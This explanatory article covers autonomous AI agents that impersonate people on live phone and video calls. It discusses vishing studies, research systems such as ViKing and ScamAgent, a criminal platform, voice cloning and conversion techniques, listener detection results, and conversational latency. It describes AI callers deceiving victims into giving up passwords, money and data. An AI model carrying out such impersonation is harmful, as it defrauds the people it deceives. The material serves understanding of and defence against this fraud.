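# Real-time impersonation by autonomous AI agents

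## What it means for an AI agent to impersonate someone live

An autonomous AI agent impersonates someone in real time when it poses as a person in a live phone or video call and no human chooses its words. A full system has a synthetic voice, which may copy a real person's; a moving face, if the call is on video; and a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which composes each reply. Businesses buy the same parts to answer customers' calls. The parts are useful to fraudsters because much of their work is talking to people one at a time.

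Social engineering means deceiving people into handing over money, information or access, rather than breaking into a machine. Phishing emails are the most familiar form. Voice phishing, or vishing, is done by phone or other voice call. *Phishing* (2021), a leaflet from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, focuses on how the caller draws the victim into conversation and builds trust.

A pretext is a false story that gives a caller a trusted identity and a reason for the request. *A Study of Targeted Telephone Scams Involving Live Attackers*, by Harris, Derakhshan and Carlsson, gives the example of "Joe from the bank", who has noticed strange activity on an account and must verify some details before fixing it. The story also has to suit the listener. In the study, callers phoned 186 students at a Californian university who had agreed to take part. Callers posing as the registrar's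 office got the information they wanted in 43.5% of calls, and callers posing as the parking office in 6%. Part of that gap came from what they asked for, since hardly anyone gives out a driver's licence number. But after controlling for the type of information, the registrar story still had about three times the odds of success, probably because only 62% of the students who heard the parking story had access to a car.

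An agent is a language model that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and memory, without a person choosing each step. While a simple chatbot answers a question and stops, an agent on a phone call has to remember what the other person has said, handle refusals and unexpected questions, and end the call at a sensible point. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), a study of how people perceive synthetic voices, describes one such research system, ScamAgent, which keeps a memory of the conversation and splits its overall goal into smaller ones.

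### Why calls persuade better than email but scaled worse

Someone who receives a dubious email can leave it for an hour or show it to a colleague, but a caller is waiting for an answer. Harris and colleagues attribute the advantage of phone scams partly to this pressure to respond quickly. Triantafyllopoulos, Spiesberger and colleagues (2025) add in *Vishing*, a survey of the research, that the caller can adapt to each thing the victim says.

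The best side-by-side figures come from the University of Twente, where the doctoral researcher Jan-Willem Bullee tried several tricks on the staff. According to the university's *UT researcher attacks colleagues* (2017), 19.3% of employees gave personal details in response to a generic phishing email and 28.9% to one that used their name. Of 162 employees who got a phone call, 40% installed software that a stranger asked them to download. Face to face, 59% handed over their office key. Because the requests differed, the percentages do not isolate the effect of the channel, though installing unknown software is at least as big a request as sharing personal details. People also underestimate their own susceptibility. In a survey of Dutch academics that Bullee describes in CREST's *Psychological manipulation*, nobody expected to install software after a cold call.

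Newer figures from companies point the same way but are limited. Verizon (2026) puts the median success rate of simulated phishing by voice and text 40% above that of email. The rates are 2% and 1.4%, as Help Net Security's *Keepnet contributes voice and SMS phishing data to the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports. Verizon's analysts had trouble finding companies that run voice and text simulations, and the 2% figure combines calls with text messages.

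Labour limited phone fraud, because a caller can talk to only one person at a time, while one program can send a phishing email to thousands. *Dial One for Scam* (2016) describes calls that researchers made to fake technical support lines, in which scammers took an average of 17 minutes to offer to fix the computer for money. Most of these scammers worked in call centres, as one would expect when every call, including the many that fail, needs a trained person from start to finish.

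### Four levels of automation

Fraudsters have several ways to save some of that labour, and they differ in who chooses the words.

The lowest level is a prepared recording or clip. In *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams*, Tu, Doupé and colleagues (2019) had an autodialer call 3,000 university employees and play a message, such as one about a tax lawsuit, that led to a request for the last four digits of their Social Security number. At least one digit was entered by 148 people (4.9%), though a few told the researchers that the digits were false. A recording costs almost nothing to play, but it cannot answer questions. Fake video of a celebrity promoting an investment also belongs at this level, however realistic it looks.

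In operator-driven impersonation, a human does the speaking and acting, and software only changes their voice or face into someone else's. A fraudster might chat normally over a webcam while the victim sees the face of an attractive stranger. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) draws on interviews with 145 insiders from scam compounds, where many workers are trafficking victims, and lists deepfakes among the technologies the insiders described.

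At the next level a human still speaks, but an AI suggests the lines. The fraudster might describe the victim's objection to a chatbot and read out the reply it proposes. Translation is a milder form of this help. The compound insiders described using language models to translate, which lets a worker court a victim in a language the worker barely knows. The fraudster can ignore a bad suggestion, but has to stay in the conversation until it ends.

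Only the autonomous caller, an agent that conducts a whole live call itself, removes that tie. The standard research example is ViKing, which Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues built from commercial services (*Sounds Vishy*, 2025). Its operator supplies a phone number, some details about the person, a goal and a character to play. ViKing then dials, holds the conversation without a human choosing its words, and reports the result. A criminal product with AI voice agents appeared in 2026. VPNCentral's *ATHR turns callback phishing into a packaged AI vishing operation* relays a report by the security company Abnormal Security on the platform, which combines such agents with scam emails, fake login pages and a live dashboard for a human operator, so one operation can mix levels.

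The word "deepfake" describes the false voice or picture, so in practice it mostly refers to prepared clips and impersonation run by a human operator. *AI is making voice fraud worse both in volume and in targeting*, published by Hiya, which sells call protection, uses the word for calls in which scammers clone the voice of someone the victim recognises. In Hiya's survey of more than 12,000 consumers, 31% believed they had received such a call within a year. The survey measured only suspicions, and even a correct suspicion would not show whether a person or a program was choosing the words.

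In the famous cases, too, the reported AI was a copy of a voice or face, not software that ran the conversation. *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Threats* (Erukude, Marella and Veluru, 2026) lists a 2019 call in the voice of a German chief executive that cost an energy company's British subsidiary $243,000, a cloned director's voice that helped fraudsters obtain $35 million through a bank manager in 2020, and the 2024 Hong Kong video conference with a fake finance chief.

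Most reported cases stop short of full automation, for good reasons. When a scam could bring in millions, a skilled human caller costs little by comparison, and a clumsy reply could lose everything. Palo Alto Networks' *Social Engineering on the Rise* describes attackers who impersonate staff to help desks in real time, with AI supporting otherwise conventional methods. Large scam operations have also already organised their labour, and 127 of the 145 compound insiders described systematic hand-offs of victims between workers. Reports probably undercount autonomous callers, because victims usually know what the voice said and how much money they lost but have no way to learn whether the caller was a person or an AI agent.

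### A particular person or a role

A caller can pose as a particular person, such as a victim's daughter or a company's finance director, or as a role, such as a bank clerk or someone from IT support. Only posing as a particular person calls for a copied voice. Victims don't expect a bank clerk to have a specific voice, so any fluent one will do, and ViKing used ready-made voices from a commercial library.

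Most everyday scams seem to require the scammer only to play a role. In AP-NORC's June 2026 poll, *Fifty-eight percent of adults report receiving scam attempts daily* (2026), Americans most often reported attempts concerning package deliveries and banks, loans or credit cards. In the recorded calls of Tu and colleagues, the choice of role mattered a great deal. Messages claiming to be from an invented university payroll office may have fooled 39 of 600 people, compared with 3 of 600 for messages claiming to be from the US tax authority, though the payroll calls also showed a local number. The difference between a recorded human voice and a synthetic one (6 and 2 successes out of 300 calls each) could not be distinguished from chance, but the test could only have detected a large difference.

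Impersonating a relative takes more preparation, because the fraudster needs a sample of the voice and has to know whom the target would rush to help, but it can also be more effective. *Bridging the Protection Gap* (2024) cites testimony to a US Senate committee about a scammer who used voice technology to pose as a victim's child and obtained money. In *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026) had 4,100 US adults listen to or read scam calls. According to the researchers' summary, *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, the most successful caller was a distressed sister with a cloned voice. For that call, 36.1% would or might comply, and the odds were over five times those for a caller claiming to be from MasterCard.

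Not all of that can be credited to the cloned voice. The sister's story also differed from the MasterCard story in every other respect, and a stranger asking for a donation, with no copied voice, tripled the odds. Participants were also judging a recording, not answering a call that sounded like their own sister, so the experiment could not measure any added effect of a familiar voice.

The two kinds of impersonation overlap at the company help desk, where an attacker may claim to be a specific employee. Whether a fraud needs voice cloning depends on whether the listener knows the voice, and the technician who answers has often never heard that employee speak. In that case, the attacker has to convince the technician by knowing names, job titles and staff numbers.

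### Three forms of uplift

Uplift is what an attacker gains from a system compared with the best tools and labour they already have. Across the scams that Heiding and colleagues tested, 16.5% of participants would or might comply with the AI caller. Judging uplift requires comparing that rate with how a human caller would have done with the same story. The best of the AI voices scored about as well as humans.

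One form of uplift is a higher success rate per call. Heiding and colleagues' evidence suggests this gain is modest so far. They attribute the main current risk to the economics of automation rather than to superhuman persuasion, though they don't rule out superhuman persuasion in later systems.

Autonomous agents also lower the cost per call. In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, a study from the security company F-Secure, Squire (2026) had ten commercial and open models play the seller in a text-chat scam that offers free furniture for a delivery fee. The buyer paid in 61% of 1,200 conversations, and running both sides cost about 2.5 cents per successful scam. The same models also played the buyers, so the 61% doesn't show how often people would pay. The cost is more informative, though text is cheaper than speech and the successful conversations typically closed by the third turn, far sooner than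 a 17-minute support call. Squire also distinguishes models that assist a human scammer from models that carry out the scam, and only the second kind does the talking.

The remaining form is that more people can commit the fraud. Abnormal's analysts say that ATHR, on sale for $4,000 plus a 10% cut, reduces the skill and coordination a phone campaign demands. But Abnormal is a security vendor judging a product advertisement, and nobody has yet measured the effect well. The effect would appear as fraud by people who could not previously have managed it, or in languages they could not previously have worked in, so comparing calls would not reveal it.

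An AI agent can be less persuasive than a trained human caller and still be more cost-effective. If it persuades half as many people per call at a tenth of the cost, it finds five times as many victims per dollar. Whether that is profitable depends on how much the caller gets from each victim and on the cost of the failed calls.

### The chain of a fraud

To succeed, a phone fraudster must reach a phone, get an answer, be believed, get the victim to comply, receive payment, and finally cash out, which means turning the payment into money that the bank or the police can no longer recover. Most attempts fail early. In an experiment by Tu and colleagues, the great majority of the 3,000 calls ended at an answering machine. After hearing the message, 256 people pressed a key to continue and 148 entered digits. Excluding those who later said they had not believed the message left 111. Gallup's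 *United States of Scams* (2026) estimates that fraudsters, across all channels, contact tens of millions of US adults each day and that tens of thousands lose money, which is on the order of one in a thousand.

AI affects some of these links more than others. Autodialers long ago made it cheap to call large numbers of people. Autonomous callers add the ability to hold a conversation with everyone who answers, even if a thousand people pick up at once. They do little to get people to answer, which depends more on the number displayed, and fraudsters could already fake that. Emails sent through ATHR get the victim to place the call instead, and may contain only a fake account alert and a phone number.

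The new parts matter most in getting the victim to believe the caller and comply. A copied voice or face helps convince the victim of the caller's identity. The language model keeps up the pretext and answers objections until the victim does as asked. It can also help beforehand by collecting information about the target, which is usually the first stage of a social engineering attack.

Payment and cash-out have changed least. An agent can talk a victim through a bank transfer, but the money needs an account to go to, and somebody has to open that account and empty it before the bank reacts. Squire's experiment did not include creating real payment accounts. In the 2019 energy-firm case, the money went through an account in Hungary to Mexico, a route that did not depend on the cloned voice. If conversation becomes nearly free, such accounts will be among the scarcer things a fraudster needs.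 A bank that freezes a suspicious transfer stops the theft whether a person or a program spoke to the victim.

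## How a voice is copied

Software can copy a voice in two ways. Voice cloning turns text into speech in a particular person's voice. Voice conversion changes a live speaker's voice into someone else's while keeping the words and timing. An autonomous caller uses cloning because its language model produces text, while a human operator uses conversion because they are already talking.

### From a recording to new speech

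Cloning starts with a reference recording of the person. A neural network called a speaker encoder turns the recording into an embedding, which is a fixed-length list of numbers, often a few hundred. The list describes how the voice sounds regardless of the words. Two recordings of the same speaker should give similar lists. The usual measure of how similar they are is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and around 0 when they are unrelated.

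The embedding then steers a text-to-speech model. *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes an openly released example, trained on over five million hours of speech in ten languages. The model represents each second of sound as 12.5 sets of 16 numbers. The first number in a set mainly carries what is being said, and the other fifteen add acoustic detail. The model predicts each set from the text, the embedding and the previous sets, and a decoder turns the sets into sound. Because the voice comes from the embedding and the words come from the text, the copy can say things the person never said.

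This system can copy a voice from three seconds of reference audio. Adding a transcript of the recording preserves more of the speaker's rhythm. The smaller version produces its first sound in 97 milliseconds when it handles one request, and in about 300 milliseconds when it handles six at once.

More audio helps up to a point. In *Alania-2*, Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues (2026) tested the Turkish cloning system that their company sells. Similarity between the clone and the real speaker rose from 0.56 with 5 seconds of reference audio to about 0.65 with 20 to 30 seconds, but with 60 seconds the speech became garbled. Fine-tuning, which means training the model further on one voice, raised similarity from 0.66 to 0.77 using one to five minutes of speech and about two minutes of computing on a data-centre chip. These are a vendor's figures from four speakers, but they suggest that seconds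 of audio are enough for a recognisable copy and that fine-tuning on a few minutes gives a closer one. Users don't need their own hardware. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) note in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* that one commercial service offered instant cloning for as little as $5 a month.

### Changing a voice as someone speaks

Voice conversion takes speech as input instead of text. *VOSSA* (2026) describes the usual design, in which the software splits the speech into its linguistic content and a representation of the speaker's identity, then rebuilds the content with the target's identity in place of the original speaker's.

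A voice conversion system has to collect a slice of speech before it can convert it, so some delay is unavoidable. The system in *MeanVC* (2025) collects 160 milliseconds of sound and processes it for another 52 on a single core of a server processor, for a total delay of about 212 milliseconds. The system in *Zero-VC* (2026) works on 20-millisecond slices, also without a graphics card, but its quoted delay of 20 milliseconds leaves out computing time. According to *SynthVC* (Guo, Ning and colleagues, 2025), most conversion systems respond slowly, sound less natural or let the original speaker's voice leak through in live use. The system presented in that paper has a total delay of 77 milliseconds.

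NCC Group, which companies hire to test their security by attacking them, demonstrated live voice conversion in 2025. Lasa, Alobera and López (2025), in *Voice Impersonation and DeepFake Vishing in Realtime*, say that an attacker needs as little as five minutes of recorded speech. Their fuller account, *Realtime AI-Supported Voice Conversion (Deepfake) and its applications on Vishing*, describes how the team took public recordings of senior staff, cleaned them up and trained a model in a few hours. A laptop with a modest graphics card was enough. The team had ruled out typing replies into a text-to-speech model because the pauses would sound unnatural. In tests on client organisations, callers using the converted voice obtained confidential information and got staff to reset passwords and change email addresses.

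The tests show that the method works on people who don't expect it, but they don't show how much the voice contributed. NCC Group, which sells these tests, gives no success rate and no comparison with the same calls in an ordinary voice. The calls displayed a faked phone number, and an experienced social engineer made them after studying how the impersonated person spoke. Voice conversion copies only the sound of a voice, so the operator has to supply the phrasing.

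### Where the copies break

Voice cloning seems to copy strong accents less accurately than standard speech. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Acoustic and Perceptual Differences Between Standard and Accented Speech*, used three commercial systems to clone 20 speakers of standard Mandarin and 20 with heavy regional accents. The 67 listeners rated clones of the accented speakers as less like the originals than clones of the standard speakers. They also found clones easier to understand than the original recordings, especially for accented speakers, which suggests that cloning had weakened the accents. The study excluded listeners from the accented speakers' dialect regions, who are the most likely to notice, so the loss of accent is probably more obvious to a speaker's own family.

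*Singlish, Can or Not?* (2026) reports that two openly available models did not reproduce a Singapore English accent from a sample of it. By contrast, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Closed-Loop Dual-Reference Guidance for Accent Control in Cross-Lingual Voice Cloning* that clones of French speakers kept a French accent in English. They built a method that removed 73% of the accent by an automatic measure. Cloning generally works worse in languages with little training data. In TechNewsWorld's *Researchers Mount Vishing Attacks With Real-Time Voice Cloning*, an adviser at the security-training company KnowBe4 said that cloning tools do poorly with native African voices, though this is a vendor's opinion and not a measurement.

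Strong emotion is harder to judge. Saygili and colleagues' Turkish system could sound warm, calm or energetic, but could not whisper or speak slowly. Instructing it to change style also reduced the similarity between its output and its own plain voice from about 0.91 to between 0.64 and 0.80. Real voices change under stress too, so a parent who hears a sobbing child may attribute any mismatch to the crying. With voice conversion, the operator can act out the emotion.

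Phone lines probably help the fraudster. Traditional ones carry little above 3,400 hertz, which removes some of what distinguishes one voice from another and some of the flaws of synthetic speech. Saygili and colleagues mention narrow high-frequency tones in some of their voices, which a phone line could cut out. They did not test this, and the main listening studies below played their clips over the internet, not by phone. Poor sound in the reference recording does hurt the fraudster. With background noise 12 decibels below the speech, the Turkish model skipped 29–49% of the words it was supposed to say.

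### Whether a voice sounds human

Accuracy alone is a poor measure of whether listeners can spot synthetic speech, since someone who calls every voice fake will catch every fake. Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell two things apart from a general leaning towards one answer. It uses two rates: the hit rate H, here the share of synthetic voices that a listener calls synthetic, and the false-alarm rate F, the share of real voices that the listener calls synthetic. The measure of ability, d′ ("d-prime"), is

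d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. A share of 50% becomes 0, 69% becomes about 0.5 and 31% becomes about −0.5.

Suppose two listeners each hear 100 synthetic voices and 100 real ones, and each flags 69 of the synthetic ones. The first also flags 31 real voices, so d′ is 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1. The second also flags 69 real voices, so d′ is 0, which means this listener is more suspicious but cannot tell the synthetic voices from the real ones.

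In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues played 16 short scam-call openings, half of them synthetic, to 22 people. Only 37.5% of the answers were correct, and d′, a measure of how well listeners could tell the two kinds apart, was close to zero. Accuracy fell below the 50% expected from guessing partly because participants could answer "unsure", which the researchers counted as wrong. Listeners often took filler words and pauses as signs of a human, but both versions of each script contained the same ones. The sample is tiny, with only two synthetic voices and two human speakers. The synthetic voices were generic voices from a commercial library, so the study is relevant to a caller posing as a bank clerk but not to a copy of a particular person's voice.

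Other generic voices have been easier to spot. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) compared 40 real voices with 40 generic synthetic ones and with clones of the real 40, each made from about four minutes of speech. In the first experiments, with 50 listeners for each comparison, listeners' ability to tell synthetic voices from real ones (d′) was 1.30 for the generic voices and 0.10 for the clones. A repeat with all three kinds together gave 0.13 for the clones and a reported 2.93 for the generic voices. The 2.93 looks too high, because listeners called 39% of the generic voices and 72% of the real ones human, which implies a value nearer 1. The clones passed as human about as often as the real voices did. However, the researchers had removed breaths and hesitations from all the recordings, and a listener on a call might have those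 clues.

Barrington and colleagues got a somewhat better result from 300 listeners and clones of 220 speakers. Listeners correctly identified 60.8% of clones and 67.4% of real voices, a d′ of about 0.7.

The largest of these studies, Müller and Choong's *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026), collected 35,532 judgments from 1,768 players of an online game that used speech from 138 systems. Players recognised 71.2% of the fakes, almost the same as in a 2021 version of the game, but only 64.1% of the real recordings, down from 72.7%. Fakes from commercial services were the hardest to recognise, at 61.3%. Müller and Choong conclude that people are no worse at hearing flaws, only more suspicious. But suspicion alone would have led players to catch more fakes, and they did not. The d′ calculated from the averages fell from about 1.2 to 0.9, so the fakes also seem to have become harder to tell from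 real speech, although the two games used different recordings.

These results probably overstate how well people detect synthetic voices on real calls. Participants knew that some voices were synthetic and had nothing else to think about, whereas someone answering the phone has no such warning. Practice with immediate feedback raised the accuracy of Müller and Choong's players from 67% in the first five rounds to 71% after fifteen. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed listeners' brain responses to synthetic voices but did not make them better at telling them from real ones.

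### Whether it sounds like her

A cloned voice can sound human without sounding like the person it copies. Barrington and colleagues tested the likeness separately by playing 304 people pairs of clips and asking whether the same person was speaking in both. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of that speaker, listeners said yes about 80% of the time. The typical listener said yes to every pair of real clips from one person, and to only 11% of pairs from two people with similar voices.

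Tang and Groh (2026) found a lower figure with harder material in *VIPBench*. They used a commercial system to clone the voices of 100 American public figures from interviews and podcasts, then asked 1,290 listeners the same question. Listeners judged a clone and a real recording to be the same person in 59% of answers, compared with 69% for two real recordings of one person and 26% for two different people of the same gender, age group and accent group. On this measure, the clones were about three-quarters of the way from a different person's voice to the real one. People are also poor at matching real recordings, which makes a fraudster's clone somewhat harder to detect.

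But most of these listeners did not know the voices. In 78% of answers, they failed to pick the speaker's name from a list of four. Matching two clips of unfamiliar voices means comparing sounds, whereas a mother recognises her daughter's voice from long-term memory. Tang and Groh cite earlier research showing that people who know a voice are better at hearing different recordings of it as one person. This could make them quicker to notice a bad copy or more willing to accept a slightly odd one.

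The evidence on familiar voices is thin. Gohsen, Libera and colleagues (2026), in *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?*, review twelve listening studies, including one in which Barnekow and colleagues cloned a university professor whose voice the 102 participants knew. Participants recognised the clone in only 37% of cases. The other 63% may include people who were undecided as well as those who were fooled, since "no idea" was a possible answer. Gohsen and colleagues also tested 30 listeners on clones of four well-known newsreaders. A simple memory task did not generally make the listeners worse at spotting the clones, but that task is much milder than being told that a relative is in trouble.

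People can also recognise a speaker in a clone that isn't a close match. *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design* (2026) gave cloned voices to designed characters, and participants often recognised the speaker but compared the voice with the one they remembered. On a call, recognition might be enough to deceive someone, especially if the displayed number and the story fit. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) describes a synthetic recording that made a Maryland high-school principal seem to make racist and antisemitic remarks. The school authorities placed him on leave, and police protected his family's home after threats against him and his family. Some of the people who believed the recording had presumably heard him speak many times.

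## How an agent holds a live phone conversation

Voice cloning only turns text into speech. To hold a conversation, an autonomous caller also has to detect when the other person has finished, recognise what they said, and start replying before the silence seems odd. Roberts, Torreira and Levinson (2015), in *The effects of processing and sequence organization*, measured 19,754 changes of speaker in American phone calls between strangers and found that the next speaker started 187 milliseconds after the last one stopped, on average, though the spread was wide and speakers often overlapped. Levinson and Torreira (2015), in *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language*, list average gaps before the answer to a yes-or-no question that range from 7 milliseconds in Japanese to 468 in Danish.

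People manage this by preparing an answer while the other person is still talking and predicting where the sentence will end. They have to start early because planning even one word takes about 600 milliseconds. Levinson and Torreira estimate that someone who waited for silence would need about 200 milliseconds to recognise it and another 350 to choose between two ready-made replies. Most voice software does wait for silence, and then has to do much more than choose between two replies.

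### One turn through a speech pipeline

A speech pipeline is a chain of separate models that turns speech into text, text into a reply, and the reply into speech. Figueiredo and colleagues built ViKing, their research system for automated scam calls, this way, with a phone service carrying the audio in and out. If the person who picks up says, "I have the letter here, but I can't see a reference number," one model transcribes the sentence, another writes a reply, and a third turns the reply into speech.

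The software first has to detect that the sentence is over. A voice activity detector labels each moment of sound as speech or not speech, and when silence lasts longer than a threshold, often about half a second, the system treats the turn as finished. Someone who pauses after "here" to look at the letter may exceed the threshold and get an answer to half a sentence. A longer threshold prevents that but delays every reply. *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026) describes the same dilemma in OpenAI's older voice products, where the large model could not start work until a tiny one had predicted that the user was done.

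Transcription adds little delay if the recogniser works while the person is still speaking, as ViKing's did, but more if it waits for the whole recording. In *VoiceAgentBench* (2025), a pipeline that transcribed short spoken questions and then answered them took up to about 800 milliseconds to produce the first piece of its answer in nine cases out of ten.

The language model then writes its reply a word or so at a time. The synthesiser can start on the first words while the model writes the rest, so the wait depends on how soon those words come and hardly on the length of the reply. ViKing sent each word to its voice service as soon as it was complete. Producing the first sound and carrying it over the phone network each add a short delay.

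### A delay budget

Hugging Face's *The Voice Agent Latency Playbook* reports how long the stages took in 23 simple turns on an ordinary pipeline with a small language model. *Voice-Light* (2026) reports stage times for a research system that saves time by drafting a reply before confirming that the other person has finished speaking.

| Stage | Hugging Face, median | Hugging Face, 95th percentile | *Voice-Light*, median |
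|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting the end of the turn | 554 ms | 858 ms | 502 ms |
| Language model's first words | 566 ms | 2,246 ms | 336 ms |
| First synthesised sound | 243 ms | 296 ms | 444 ms |
| Whole wait, as measured | 1,392 ms | 3,384 ms | 758 ms |

The Voice-Light stages would take nearly 1.3 seconds if run one after another. Overlapping them cuts the typical wait to about three quarters of a second, although the stage figures come from 13 turns and the total from 36. The saving depends on whether the system can use its draft. In the 13 turns, the median wait was 667 milliseconds when it could and 1,513 milliseconds in the four turns when it couldn't.

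The 95th percentile is the wait that only one turn in twenty exceeds, so with 23 turns it depends on one or two slow replies. Nearly all the extra time in those replies came from the language model. *Building Enterprise Realtime Voice Agents from Scratch* (2026) found the same pattern. The first sound consistently took about 220 milliseconds, while the language model's first words took between 278 and 784 milliseconds. A call with thirty exchanges is therefore likely to contain at least one awkward silence, even if the typical reply is quick.

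None of these figures includes the delay added by a phone line. CallSphere, which sells voice agents, quotes targets from the phone-service company Twilio of 1,115 milliseconds of delay for the person on the line and 885 within Twilio's platform. The difference implies that the network adds about 230 milliseconds, though these are targets, not measurements. Including it brings the total to about 1.6 seconds for the ordinary pipeline and 1.0 second for Voice-Light, roughly nine and five times the average gap between human speakers.

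Real calls can be slower still. *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (2026) timed the wait from outside the system, because the delay a voice framework reports is only part of what the person on the line experiences. For replies that needed no outside information, the median wait was 1.8 seconds with Pipecat and 2.1 with LiveKit, two popular frameworks. Each use of a tool, such as looking up a price, added about a second, and about two thirds of the replies used one. An autonomous caller that consults notes about its target would presumably be delayed in a similar way.

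Engineers can bring the total delay below a second. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026), on voice agents that talk to patients, puts end-of-turn detection and transcription at 150 to 300 milliseconds and the first sound at 100 to 200. That leaves the language model about half a second if the reply is to start within one second. Pauses begin to feel disruptive to people using a computer at roughly that point, but a shorter delay may still seem odd to someone who thinks they are talking to a human.

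How odd a pause seems depends on what was said before it. Levinson and Torreira report that gaps of 700 milliseconds or more tend to come before unwelcome answers, and that listeners interpret them that way. In one call they quote, a man asks whether someone will be in the office on Monday, hears two seconds of silence and answers his own question: "Probably not." A person who asks a supposed bank clerk which branch she is calling from, and waits two seconds for a reply, may suspect evasion before suspecting software. Clerks also pause to look things up, so a slow reply is weak evidence of either.

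### What broke in ViKing

Figueiredo and colleagues had ViKing, which used models from 2023 and 2024, make 720 calls to 240 volunteers, who played the secretary of an invented company. In three quarters of the calls, its average delay was 2.1 seconds or less, and the line was silent during these delays. About three quarters of the volunteers said afterwards that they had noticed delays, if only rarely. The researchers also revealed that the caller was an AI and asked what had aroused suspicion. Slow replies accounted for 21% of the answers, behind an unnatural voice or way of speaking (28%) and a lack of emotion (24%).

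The researchers had already tried to shorten the wait, but this made ViKing treat a slightly longer gap in someone's speech as the end of their turn, so it sometimes talked over people who had only paused. One volunteer noticed that it couldn't cope with the lulls while a secretary looks something up, and seemed to take any silence as its turn to talk.

ViKing had particular trouble with spelling. People read out a password or a Social Security number one character at a time, at uneven intervals. ViKing often cut in and processed the first few characters as the whole answer, so the person had to start again. This happened in only 45 calls, 15 of them scam attempts, but all 15 scam attempts involved a password or a Social Security number. Password calls that involved spelling had a significantly lower success rate.

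ViKing also stopped transcribing while its own voice was playing. In about half the calls its replies averaged more than 15 seconds, although its instructions called for brevity. Anyone who interrupted such a reply to ask who was calling would have got no reaction until it ended. Another volunteer noticed the absence of small acknowledgements, such as "mhmm", that show someone is still there.

A few errors came from the language model, not from timing. In one call ViKing introduced itself by the name of the person it was phoning, and in others it read out an unfilled placeholder instead of the chief executive's name.

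Newer pipelines have fixed much of the timing problem. *HiThink Turn* (2026) adds a module that uses the person's words as well as silence to determine whether a reply is due. With it, a pipeline started its replies after 0.625 seconds on average. The module also reacts to an interruption as soon as it recognises one, without waiting for the complete sentence. That raised the share of interruptions it answered properly from 89% to 98% and cut the average time to a decision from 3.4 seconds to 1.3.

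### Models that listen while they talk

A more radical fix is to replace the chain with a speech-to-speech model, which takes in sound and produces sound directly, so it needs no separate transcript. In the *VoiceAgentBench* comparison, one such model began its answer within about 40 milliseconds, while the pipeline took up to 800. But the early commercial versions still worked in turns. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) says the company's previous voice mode could mistake a brief pause or a background noise for the end of the user's turn.

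A full-duplex model listens and talks at the same time. It processes sound in short slices, often a fraction of a second long. During each slice, it takes in the other person's audio and produces its own, which may be speech or silence. No separate signal has to mark the end of a turn. The model can produce a pause, an "mm-hm" or a laugh the same way it produces words, and it can stop in the middle of a word because it keeps listening while it talks.

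People on the phone often talk over each other, but only briefly. In the American phone calls that Levinson and Torreira analysed, 30% of speaker changes involved an overlap, yet both people were talking at once only 3.8% of the time. Of 200 overlaps they examined, 73% involved a backchannel, a short signal such as "yeah" or "uh-huh" that encourages the other person to continue. A pipeline that stops at every sound will break off whenever the listener murmurs agreement, but the listener cannot interrupt a pipeline that ignores every sound.

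OpenAI brought GPT-Live to ChatGPT users in July 2026 and opened it to outside developers in September, with support for phone calls. According to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026), the model scored 30 percentage points higher than its turn-based predecessor on Full-Duplex-Bench, a widely used test of conversational timing. The language-learning company Speak found that the model interrupted learners almost 80% less often than earlier systems.

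In October, the payments company Block released a research preview of a model that learned to talk only from recorded human conversation, without text. The model runs on a high-end laptop. In clips on Block's *Dessa* page, it laughs in the middle of a sentence, gasps at a surprise and finishes a speaker's sentence when the speaker can't remember a film title. Block picked the clips by hand, as Croucher (2026) notes in *The robotic voice was a safety feature. Now it's gone*. Croucher worries more about losing the robotic voice, which used to let people know at once that nobody was there. The clips show that software can now produce the cues ViKing's volunteers missed, but they don't show how often it gets them right.

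Independent tests show more uneven results. *An LLM Is All You Need* (2026) explains that the original Full-Duplex-Bench checks whether a model stays quiet when the user pauses, keeps talking through a backchannel, takes the turn when the user finishes, and yields when the user interrupts. A model can do well on some of these and badly on others. In *DuplexSLA* (2026), the researchers' own model handled backchannels correctly 98% of the time, while no rival system exceeded 40%. Openly available full-duplex models did very badly on mid-sentence pauses unless their developers had trained them specifically to handle them.

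The new design still has to trade fast replies against waiting through a speaker's pauses. *D2* (2026) reports results for one model with slices of different lengths. With 80-millisecond slices, it replied in 0.52 seconds but stayed quiet through only 21% of the pauses in the test. With slices of just over a second, it stayed quiet through 62% but took 1.38 seconds to reply. The faster version could still cut off someone spelling out a password, and the slower one is nearly as slow as a pipeline.

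Removing the turn detector does not guarantee faster replies either. *SPEARBench* (2026) found that most full-duplex models answered questions more slowly than models that take turns, although most also never interrupted. OpenAI's GPT-realtime-2, which relies on turn detection, interrupted in 23.6% of dialogues, for less than half a second on average. In the Spanish phone test, GPT-Live took a median of 2.1 seconds for replies that needed no tool, about the same as LiveKit and slower than Pipecat. For now, full-duplex models improve the handling of overlapping speech more reliably than they shorten reply times.

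### What they give up

Talking well and thinking well are hard to combine in one model that must respond several times a second. Block says that Dessa learned from hundreds of times fewer words than a text model does. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested six voice systems on recordings of real people who hesitated and changed their minds while making multi-step requests. The most accurate, GPT-Realtime, got 60% of the tasks right and interrupted in 13.5% of cases. Gemini Live 3.1 was quickest, at 4.25 seconds, but replied to only 78% of requests. The traditional pipeline always replied but took 10.12 seconds. All six had trouble when speakers corrected themselves, as people often do when reading out numbers.

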